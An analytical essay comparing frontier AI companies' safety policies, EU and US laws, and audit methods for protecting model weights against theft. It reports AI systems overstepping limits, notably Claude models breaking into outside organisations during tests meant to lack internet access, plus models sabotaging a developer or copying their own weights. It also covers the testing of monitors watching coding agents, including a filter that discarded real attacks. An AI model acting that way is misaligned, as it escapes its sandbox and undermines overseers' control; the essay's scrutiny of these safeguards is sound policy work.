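Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) dates from April 2026. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* came out in April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

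| Threshold | Security attached | Thief to stop | Form of the objective | If the security falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 or better | Opportunistic thieves | A strong argument | Anthropic reports the shortfall but doesn't have to stop |
| Anthropic: replaces the rare experts needed to design new ones | ASL-3 or better; SL4 recommended for the industry | Well-resourced groups | A strong argument | Same |
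| Anthropic: automates AI research or doubles the pace of progress | Security research and full records of development; SL4 recommended for the industry | Teams backed by leading states | A strong argument | Anthropic delays only if certain conditions about competitors hold |
| OpenAI: "High" capability | Security controls during development | None in the threshold | List of controls | No release until the risk is low enough |
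| OpenAI: "Critical" capability | Further safeguards, unspecified in 2025 | None in the threshold | Unspecified in 2025 | Development stops until safeguards are sufficient |
| Google: serious help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | SL2 with additions ("2+") | Well-resourced non-state groups; insiders | By attacker | Work on the model stops, unless Google judges its existing security adequate |
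| Google: has substantially sped up AI progress | SL3 | Criminal gangs; insiders | By attacker | Same |
| Google: fully automates a research team | SL4 | Standard state operations | By attacker | Same |

### Anthropic's original levels

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, paired each capability level with an AI Safety Level (ASL), a set of safeguards that included protection against theft of the weights. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't get the safeguards ready in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, from May 2025, still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection.

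Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined. It expected that some of the later safeguards, such as making a model robust against misuse by states, would be difficult or impossible for one company. In its announcement *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it explained that it had hoped governments would see the danger and help by the time those safeguards were needed.

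In October 2024 Anthropic also replaced much of its detailed list of ASL-3 safeguards with an overall standard, and clarified which attackers the standard covered. Anthropic could then weaken its commitment without changing any security controls, by removing a type of attacker from those the standard covers.

### Which insiders count

On 14 May 2025, shortly before first applying ASL-3, Anthropic reduced the range of attackers that the security standard was meant to protect against. Until then the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an expert employee working for a foreign intelligence service. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders, even those acting alone.

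The word "sophisticated" is misleading here, because the exclusion depends less on skill than on access to the systems that process the weights. A researcher who has never hacked anything counts as sophisticated if her job gives her that access.

Anthropic gave a reason for each of the two dangers that ASL-3 was supposed to address. For chemical and biological weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, than from theft, and that the few employees capable of theft didn't add much to the risk. For models that can do the work of a junior AI researcher, it worried mainly about a model sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

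The second reason is sound but limited. The first is weaker because a single employee can publish the weights, and anyone can then use the model without safeguards. Both the LLaMA and the Mistral leaks came from trusted people. A jailbreak may well be more likely than a leak in any given year, but the developer can fix a jailbreak and cannot recall published weights.

Critics then questioned whether Anthropic met even the narrower standard. Anthropic offers Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop their own models. Some of these companies' staff work in the buildings where Claude runs, and the dispute was about how to classify them.

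Anthropic's ASL-3 standard was supposed to stop corporate spies, but it can be read two ways if a cloud company's managers tell their own technicians to copy the weights. On one reading, this is corporate espionage, so Anthropic would have needed protection against people with physical access to the machines. It probably didn't have that in 2025, because the makers of AI chips weren't yet designing them to withstand physical attack. Anthropic did require its partners to have protections equivalent to its own, but these would do little to stop a partner from stealing the weights itself. On the other reading, the technicians are insiders with access to systems that process the weights. The standard didn't cover such insiders, so Anthropic could have met it with the same security.

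A theft like this is unlikely, because a cloud company would risk lawsuits and its other customers' trust. But the choice of definition greatly affects how much Anthropic promised. The chances of theft below are made up and are the same in every column.

| Possible thief | Chance of theft in a year | March 2025 wording | May 2025, cloud staff count as corporate spies | May 2025, cloud staff count as insiders |
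|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside criminals | 1% | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Employees without access to the weights' systems | 0.5% | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Employees with access | 2% | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | 1% | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Cloud partners' staff with access | 2% | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
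| Total risk outside the standard | | 1% | 3% | 5% |

The chances add up to 6.5%. About 15% of the risk falls outside the standard under the March wording, and 77% does under the narrowest reading of the May wording. In the last column, Anthropic could truthfully report meeting ASL-3 while most of the risk remained.

### What Anthropic will do alone

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, dated 24 February 2026, introduced two lists, one of what the company plans to do whatever other companies do and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. On the industry list, the recommended security for Anthropic's two most serious misuse thresholds is "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Anthropic itself promises at least ASL-3 for the weapons threshold. For automated research, it promises "moonshot" projects to look for unusual ways of stopping the best-resourced attackers, and central records of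 all critical development work, which AI will search for signs of theft or sabotage.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: its ambiguous test results did little to persuade others to act, the American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules, and the higher levels might be impossible for one company to reach. To support the third reason, it quoted RAND's judgement about SL5.

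Anthropic's reasoning is that if it paused and its rivals didn't, the companies with the weakest protection would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic said that this situation hadn't yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It also considered defining the higher levels so loosely that it could easily meet them, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

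That last point deserves some credit, since a quiet redefinition would have been much harder to notice. But the quotation from RAND only weakly supports the policy, because Anthropic recommends SL4, which RAND never called impossible. The practical question is how much of SL4's cost one company should accept.

Anthropic's industry list has the same weakness as Google's SL4 recommendation. It asks developers to make sure that stealing the model wouldn't make any team much more dangerous, even one backed by a leading state, but SL4 isn't meant to stop a state's top-priority operations.

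The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, listed it among the ways he thought Anthropic had fallen short, because it gave up the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a list of decisions that had put the company at some disadvantage, including very strict biological filters and a delay to its Mythos model.

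The critics have the stronger argument, at least on the narrow point. The decisions on Amodei's list are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices. But the purpose of an if-then commitment was to bind the company in advance, so that outsiders didn't have to trust its judgement when the time came. A promise to stop is easy to make while the threshold is years away, and Anthropic withdrew this one when the thresholds were getting close. It may still have been right that stopping alone would do more harm than good, but if so, the original promise was a mistake, and the people who relied on it have a fair complaint.

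### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic kept some commitments to delay, but they depend on its competitors. The commitments apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated research threshold.

If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can also make a strong argument for containment, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor adopts a much better measure that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

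Neither commitment to delay covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Such a race is where a commitment to delay is most needed, because every developer is moving fast and at least one has weights that are easy to steal. Anthropic added in April 2026 that it might also pause in other circumstances. It says it would "strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the decision to the company.

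Developers will also seldom have the required "clear evidence" that no rival is close, because they rarely know what their rivals are about to finish. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported rapid progress in the company's internal research.

### The research threshold in November 2026

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing that Anthropic made with the American financial regulator on 10 November 2026, before selling shares to the public. In the filing, Anthropic said it had met the automated research threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

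The threshold can be met in either of two ways. Models could become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Alternatively, AI progress could reach twice both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, with automation plausibly responsible for a large part of the increase. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, so if more computing power and better methods together normally gave a ninefold improvement each year, they would have to give an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

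Anthropic had revised this definition in July so that the threshold is not met if AI tools only make up for a slowdown elsewhere. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its old speed without AI, but AI keeps it at the old speed, then AI has doubled the pace without any visible acceleration. Anthropic argues that such a trend might well continue as it is instead of accelerating out of control. This is reasonable, but it means that the threshold depends on an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI.

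People with much the same information can therefore disagree about when the threshold was crossed. Anthropic wrote on 9 November that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not itself met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. METR, a Californian non-profit that measures what AI models can do, had already examined private data from the company. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that, from her reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's policy, progress had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" line.

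The May 2025 policy would have committed Anthropic to have adequate safeguards for such models or not train them. Under version 3.4, it must continue its security projects and publish reports on the risk, with an outside reviewer, but it doesn't have to reach SL4. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, promised on 5 November that the company would soon report where it stood against its policy and announce new security measures, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

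Anthropic publishes its goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and publicly grades itself against them, but it says they aren't hard commitments. Such goals can still produce results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company completed one nearly three months early, by building an automated system that searches for ways around its biological weapons filters. Research into "unprecedented" security is much harder to grade than this work on jailbreaks, because the company can complete a research project without becoming any better protected against theft by a state.

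The 2026 versions also changed what Anthropic asks a developer to demonstrate. Anthropic found lists of controls too rigid for future models, and it now asks for "a strong argument" that theft won't make catastrophe significantly more likely. In making that argument, a developer can consider the model, the thief and the defences together. Anthropic concedes that companies may have very different ideas of what counts as a strong argument, and it would like third parties to judge.

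### Google's recommended levels

Google also separates what it recommends from what it promises, but did so earlier and less prominently. Google DeepMind (2025) first recommended a security level for each of its thresholds in February 2025, as the minimum the whole field should apply. A footnote in the current version of the policy explains that Google means RAND's goals for each level, not its lists of measures.

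Google's reasons for its security levels vary with the danger. It gives manipulation, meaning a model that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in important matters, the same 2+ level as weapons and cyberattacks. It argues that harm from manipulation builds up slowly and that society can defend itself in other ways, so very expensive security isn't justified. The manipulation threshold is exploratory, and Google expects it may change a lot. For a model that can automate a research team, Google accepts SL4 even though it may slow innovation substantially, because a thief with enough computing power could quickly build something much more dangerous.

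In April 2026 Google added lower thresholds for risks that are significant but not severe. One covers a model's ability to understand its situation and get around basic oversight. The lower thresholds have no recommended security level, and Google decides case by case whether its existing security is adequate.

Google can make the same sort of decision about the higher thresholds. Work on a dangerous model may continue if its weights have the recommended security or if Google judges their security adequate. One reason it gives for judging security adequate is that it at least matches the security of other models with similar abilities. Suppose Google's model can automate a research team and a rival's equally capable model has SL2 security. Google could then decide that SL2 is enough for its own model, although it recommends SL4. If every developer reasoned this way, nobody would have to be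 first to pay for SL4, and the recommendation would have no effect. Google can also decide that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks, in which case it doesn't need to secure them.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes the 2+ level but points out that the policy still relies on Google's internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

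### Whether one company's security is worth having

Google defends its position by arguing that its recommendations will be "of limited social utility" unless every frontier developer follows them. A simple calculation gives this some support. Suppose three developers have equally dangerous models, and each model has an independent 20% chance of being stolen in a given year.

| Who improves security | Chance of theft at each developer | Chance that at least one model is stolen |
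|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20%, 20%, 20% | 49% |
| One developer | 2%, 20%, 20% | 37% |
| All three | 2%, 2%, 2% | 6% |

One developer's effort lowers the overall risk by about 12 percentage points, and all three together lower it by 43. The benefit of acting alone may be smaller, because a thief who gives up on the best-defended company can turn to the others. If that raised the chance of theft at each of the others from 20% to about 28%, the first developer's effort would not have reduced the overall risk.

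If one developer is ahead and nobody else has a comparable model, cutting its chance of theft from 20% to 2% cuts the overall risk by the same amount, whatever the others do. Even among close rivals, each company's newest model usually has some ability that the others lack. So the argument that one company's security achieves little by itself is strongest for a company in the middle of the pack and weakest for the leader, whose weights a state would most want. Anthropic's policy reflects this by promising to delay when it clearly has the lead, though only if it can find the evidence.

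Neither company has shown that improving security is useless when only one developer does it. A pause gives rivals time to catch up. Better security also slows a developer down, but it keeps the developer's most valuable asset away from those rivals, which partly offsets the delay.

Anthropic also describes an industry-wide approach in which security would only need to stop the strongest plausible thieves who aren't bound by a credible safety regime. Developers under the regime wouldn't have to treat one another as threats to their weights. The required security level might even fall if the leading states joined. This depends on every member keeping commitments it could secretly break.

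### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI has two thresholds for each kind of danger. A model reaches the High level in biology if it meaningfully helps a novice make a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole laboratory process for a known one without human intervention. At the High level, OpenAI requires security controls while the model is in development and safeguards against misuse before release. At the Critical level, it requires sufficient safeguards during development even if it never plans to release the model.

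OpenAI's commitment is stronger on paper than Anthropic's current one because it doesn't depend on what competitors do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the site AI Lab Watch, argues that the commitment is still weak because OpenAI doesn't say how sure it has to be that the safeguards work. The post also notes that OpenAI hadn't specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

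That omission became important in August 2026, when OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. Eleven days later it announced that it was strengthening its monitoring and containment at every stage of training and rewriting the framework. It was therefore working out what its highest threshold required after one of its models had possibly reached it. In May it had published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explaining how its practices fit new laws, but the Preparedness Framework remained the basis for how it handles the most serious risks.

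### Meta, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025. Eleven of them, including all five discussed here, included measures to protect model weights, but fewer set conditions for stopping work.

| Company | Dangers covered | Conditions for halting release | Conditions for halting development |
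|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Malicious use; loss of control | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy | Yes | Yes |
| NVIDIA | Weapons; cyberattacks; persuasion; large-scale discrimination | No | Yes |

The last column matters more for theft, because a thief can also steal an unreleased model. xAI and Amazon can therefore follow their policies exactly and still have a dangerous model that is poorly protected.

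Companies also differ in how they decide when these measures apply. Microsoft uses judgement to rate each capability as low, medium, high or critical risk, while xAI relies heavily on numerical test scores. METR didn't count NVIDIA among the companies with capability thresholds because NVIDIA's risk categories also depend on how a model will be used and how independently it acts.

The policies also differ in what they compare a model with. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Google compares with a world that has no generative AI. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible. Suppose anyone can already download an open model that guides a novice through making a weapon, and a company then trains a private model that does it equally well. The private model would cross OpenAI's threshold and probably Google's, but Meta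 could argue that it doesn't cross Meta's because the open model already makes the catastrophe possible.

Meta's comparison more closely measures the harm that a theft would add. But it lets the accepted risk rise gradually, because each company can cite what the last one released. OpenAI's fixed baseline prevents this, but sometimes requires a company to guard an ability that criminals already have.

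## What laws and official codes require

Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act's *Article 55* has required companies that offer a general-purpose AI model with "systemic risk" in Europe to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. A company can't rewrite this requirement the way Anthropic rewrote its own safety policy in 2026.

Article 55 sets out this duty without mentioning weights or theft, which appear instead in a recital. Recitals are introductory passages that help courts interpret a law but create no duties of their own. This one (European Commission, *Recital 115*) lists dangers that protection should take into account, including theft, unauthorised access and accidental leaks, and suggests securing the weights, algorithms, servers and data.

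Systemic risk is meant to depend on a model's capability, but EU law presumes it for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations). The European Commission can also designate models below this threshold, which it says is under review.

Training compute is easy to measure but a poor indicator of how dangerous a model is. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code for these models assumed that it would cover only five to 15 companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that hundreds of models may pass the compute threshold within a few years. Dangerous models may also fall below it as training methods improve.

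### The attackers that the Code names

"Adequate" is vague, so the Commission had independent experts write a code of practice, published in July 2025. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way for a company to meet its duties under Article 55. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has the legal duty and must show in some other way that its protection is adequate. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta isn't on the list.

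Each signatory must set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and "non-state external threats", which the Code defines as the equivalent of ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major attack infrastructure, but no access to the company. Apart from the currency, this is RAND's description of a criminal gang at OC3, the class of attack that SL3 should stop.

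The final Code doesn't require SL3 by name. METR's early example of a compliant framework included security "meeting at least RAND SL3", but the Code mentions RAND's 2024 study only as guidance that companies can compare their measures with. Like RAND's definitions, the Code doesn't give a number for how likely attackers should be to fail.

The Code defines insiders more broadly than RAND does. Its definition covers senior managers, senior researchers, spies who have infiltrated the company, and AI models that copy their own weights. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excluded threats from employees with access to the systems that hold the weights, so the company would need a broader security goal to satisfy the Code.

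It is less clear whether a company must defend against states. The Code doesn't name them, but a company's security goal must also cover "other expected threat actors", given what its models can do now and are expected to do. A company could try to avoid the cost of SL4 by saying it doesn't expect a state to attack. Anthropic would find it hard to say this because it has described frontier weights as targets for sophisticated state actors.

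### Twenty-five measures, with room for substitutes

The Code pairs 25 objectives with measures for achieving them. The table gives examples and compares them with RAND's benchmarks.

| Purpose | Examples from the Code | RAND's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| General security | Multi-factor login, email filtering, regular software updates | SL3 sets a deadline of two days for critical updates |
| Protecting stored weights | A register of every copy, alerts if someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, strong encryption | SL3 also limits the weights to a few central places |
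| Protecting weights in use | Confidential computing "as appropriate", security reviews of interfaces, limits on output | Confidential computing starts at SL4 |
| Insiders | Background checks, training, isolated environments for AI models | SL3 repeats the screening of people with access every six months |
| Checking the defences | Trial attacks, tests of staff integrity, outside reviews where needed | SL3 requires an elite outside team and two independent layers |

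The Code's list is mostly looser than RAND's for the same attackers. For example, it doesn't require two people to approve a change to sensitive code, and it requires companies to limit how many people have direct access but sets no number. But the list is a minimum, so a company that has all 25 measures still hasn't met the commitment if it can't stop the attackers in its Security Goal.

A company can replace a listed measure if the substitute achieves the same objective. For example, the Code calls for storing encryption keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip inside the computer. A company that keeps its keys in a separate, better-protected system could argue that this prevents unauthorised access equally well. The company must justify the change in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. This makes a weak substitute harder to justify,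 provided the AI Office has the time and expertise to examine the argument.

The Code also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. Since open models trail closed ones by about four months in general ability, a closed model could become exempt within months of its release. The wording leaves unclear whether the exemption applies when the open model is better overall but worse at biology, for example. A company that relied on the overall comparison could stop protecting a model that is still worth stealing for its ability in biology.

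### When a company must stop or report

Signatories may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin. This is stricter than Anthropic's policy, under which the company can report a shortfall in security and continue. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. These must normally include measurable capability levels, at least one of which the model hasn't reached. The company can also phase in its security as capabilities grow.

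The company must send the AI Office a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market. The report must describe the Security Goal, all the security measures and how they meet the goal, but the public gets at most a summary. The weights will have existed for months before the model's release, so the AI Office may see the details of how they are protected only after the period when stealing them would give a thief the longest head start.

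If someone steals the weights, the company must report it within five days of learning, or reasonably suspecting, that its model was involved. The definition of exfiltration covers unauthorised access as well as copying. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. These deadlines are useful only for thefts that the company notices, and it probably doesn't notice many of those by states.

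The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), it can request information, demand access to models, order recalls, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Recalling a model from the market can't recover stolen weights, so the power to ask about security before a theft is probably the most valuable of these.

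### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European figure. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

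SB 53 doesn't name a class of attacker, list any security measures or require an independent audit. A company could comply by describing SL2 protection for a model that needs SL4, as long as it provided the protection it described. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

Theft of model weights is a reportable incident under SB 53 only if it results in death or injury. The developer then has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is imminent danger to life. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly for research, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft under this provision. This condition makes little sense, because the best time to warn other developers and prepare for misuse is before anyone gets hurt.

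New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

### Anthropic's proposal for a federal law

In June 2026 Anthropic published a proposal, written mainly for the US Congress, that would require any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights to be reported within 15 days, even if no one was hurt (Anthropic, 2026). Developers would also have to maintain a security programme that is robust to outsiders and insiders and "scaled to the consequences of compromise", describe it publicly in general terms, and give a government agency the details on request.

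| Text | What brings a developer under it | Attacker named | Measures listed | Deadline for reporting theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Capability, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | No | No | "Without undue delay" for serious incidents |
| EU Code of Practice | The same, if the company signs | Yes | 25 | Five days |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP; also $500 million in revenue for the security framework | No | No | 15 days, if the theft leads to death or injury |
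| Anthropic's proposal | 10^25 FLOP, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Only "external and insider threats" | Regular penetration testing | 15 days |

The spending test would cover a company that trains powerful models for its own use and sells very little. The proposal would also extend security duties to outside evaluators with privileged access to a model and create channels for developers to warn one another about distillation.

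Anthropic's proposal enforces security less strictly than testing. It lists civil penalties for developers that skip evaluations, don't publish a framework or fail to report incidents, but none specifically for protecting the weights poorly. A developer would have to certify each year that it had followed its own framework, and could be penalised for materially misrepresenting this. A developer that certified honestly but had weak security might therefore avoid a penalty, unless a reviewer found that its deployed models posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

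Anthropic would be subject to this law, so it has an interest in duties that it can already meet. In its own policy, Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 across the industry for the most dangerous models, but its proposal doesn't mention any security level. Anthropic does accept costs in the proposal that a purely self-interested company might have avoided, such as penalties that rise with worldwide revenue. It also argues that Congress shouldn't override state AI laws unless it enacts a federal regime at least as strong as the proposal.

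### Lessons from other industries

Several American industries already must meet security standards because regulators or industry bodies decided that market pressure wasn't enough. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares the rules for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards and government contractors. The RAND team also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

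Mitch and colleagues found that successful regimes need a capable body in charge, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties or lost benefits for companies that don't comply. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security gaps were more common. They also recommended matching the burden to each company's risk and size, and involving the industry in writing the rules. Their findings come from a handful of cases shaped by different political circumstances, and the team doesn't present any regime as a model to copy.

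California has penalties, but its only security requirements are the ones each company writes for itself. Europe has both requirements and penalties, but the AI Office, which is in charge of them, may be the weak point. In 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted the office's safety unit expanded to 100 people, and warned that the Commission's usual hiring methods would lose the best candidates to places like Britain's AISI.

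Mitch and colleagues then outlined four options for the United States and rated each one:

| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by the government | High | High | High |
| Approval required to sell AI to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
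| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

The team based these ratings on judgement rather than measurement. The choice depends mostly on how dangerous one expects frontier models to become and whether companies will protect them voluntarily. Developers have the money, expertise and commercial motive to guard their weights, but competition may lead them to spend too little on security. Strict rules could shut out smaller companies or help foreign competitors that don't have to follow them.

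Only the first option is meant to protect against states. It would require a new law and a new institute in the Department of Commerce with the power to inspect companies, run its own trial attacks and suspend operations. A company could refuse to sell to federal agencies or leave an industry scheme if the requirements became too expensive, so anything close to SL4 would probably be hard to enforce through those options. They could still work for SL3, which costs far less and which companies have more commercial reason to want.

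## How a claimed level is checked, and what the checks have found

RAND designed its benchmarks as guidelines, so there is no official certificate for meeting them. A company that says it is at SL3 is claiming that a criminal gang or an insider would probably fail to steal its weights. Nobody can observe this directly, but an assessor can check that particular defences exist, attack them, and look at what has gone wrong in the past. The assessor then has to judge how a real thief would fare.

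### Audits

An auditor works through a list of controls, such as RAND's 262 for SL3, and asks for evidence of each one. A company can easily show that a control exists, for example with a written rule or a server setting. Showing that it works every time takes longer, so SOC 2 Type 2, an audit that many software companies' customers ask for, covers a period of months.

Auditors usually check a sample of cases. Suppose staff may open the weights only with a colleague's approval, but 2% of the time someone gets in without it. An auditor who checks 25 cases has a 60% chance of finding nothing wrong. With 150 cases, the chance is about 5%. Even a large sample won't reveal access through a bypass that the log doesn't record. The company's list of exceptions and bypasses is therefore probably the most useful document an auditor can ask for.

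An audit also covers only the systems that the company and the auditor agree to include. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weights are at most as secure as the cloud companies that host them. That must be true of any copy those companies hold, so an audit of only the developer's own network can't establish the developer's security level.

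Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) says the company has tried to align its security broadly with SOC 2 Type 2 and two international standards, ISO 27001 for information security and ISO 42001 for managing AI. The company also added its own measures to protect weights. None of the three standards specifies which attackers a company must be able to stop, so a company could meet all three and still be at SL2.

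### Test attacks

In a penetration test, hired hackers look for flaws in an agreed set of systems, often for a few weeks, and hand over a list of what they found. A red team is instead given a goal and chooses its own route, usually without most of the staff knowing. To test how well model weights are protected, the developer can put a decoy, a file of random numbers as large as the real weights, behind the same protections and ask the red team to get it out. This also shows whether the security staff notice, and how much of the file leaves before they stop it. In 2024 RAND listed outside red-teaming among seven measures that few developers had adopted but all could adopt within a year.

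A successful test attack is much stronger evidence than a failed one. Suppose a red team can break into 30% of the systems that a state could break into, and 2% of those that a state couldn't. If an observer initially sees a 50% chance that a state could break into the developer's system, that probability rises to 94% if the team succeeds but drops only to 42% if it fails.

Testers' failure to break in is weak evidence that a system would stop a stronger attacker, because a test is so much smaller than a real operation. Five testers working for six weeks put in 30 person-weeks, while an operation at RAND's OC4 level, with 100 people working for a year, puts in about 5,200. The same system could also resist most amateurs but fail against most top states. For one attack, which uses an existing flaw in the software that runs the model, RAND estimated an amateur's chance of success at below 20%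 and a top state's at above 80%.

Testers also have to obey the law, so they can't blackmail an employee or break into a supplier that hasn't agreed to the test. SL3's testers start with an employee's login, which partly makes up for these limits. The login is probably more useful than hiring the same team again, since that team may well miss the same flaws twice.

Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* describe another kind of outside testing, a bug bounty programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws. It can attract far more testers than a single contract, but most of them can examine only what is visible from outside the company.

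At least one outside test within a frontier developer is public. In February and March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, which is a defence against a model acting as an insider. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the tester found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), adds that none was as severe as those the company already knew about, which he didn't find reassuring. Since one person found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks, there are probably more.

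### Tests of insiders and premises

Testers can follow an employee through a locked door, leave a rigged USB cable on a desk, or send staff messages from a fake recruiter. These tests measure carelessness better than disloyalty, because no company can realistically test whether an employee who refuses a staged bribe of $5,000 would accept a real one of $5 million or give in to a threat against their family.

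Testers can also submit improper requests for access and count how many a second person approves. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, uses a similar check, asking users to approve many commands before it runs them. In its February report, Anthropic judged this review weak even against simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant. It thought users probably stop being careful because almost every command is harmless. Requests for the weights are rarer and presumably get more attention, but an auditor who confirms that two people approved a request still doesn't know whether the second one read it.

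The whole chain of detection needs testing too. Anthropic has an AI model check a sample of what its coding agents do. In staged attacks, this monitor caught 91% of 187 cases in one set, and 98% and 100% in two smaller ones. On real work, it raised about 10,000 alarms a week, so a second model filtered them, and a researcher read summaries of the rest and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic hadn't tested the filter in February, but by August it had tested a newer version of the system. Mowshowitz reports that the second stage reduced false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real attacks. The first-stage results alone would therefore have made the system look far better than it was.

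### Incident records

A company's incident record contains only what the company noticed. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside organisations during security tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report that the break-ins went back to April (*Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*). Anthropic found them only when it reviewed 141,006 test runs, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. In August, a larger search found an incident from January, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. US Representative Casar's office complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic hadn't fully answered whether the first three incidents were the only ones.

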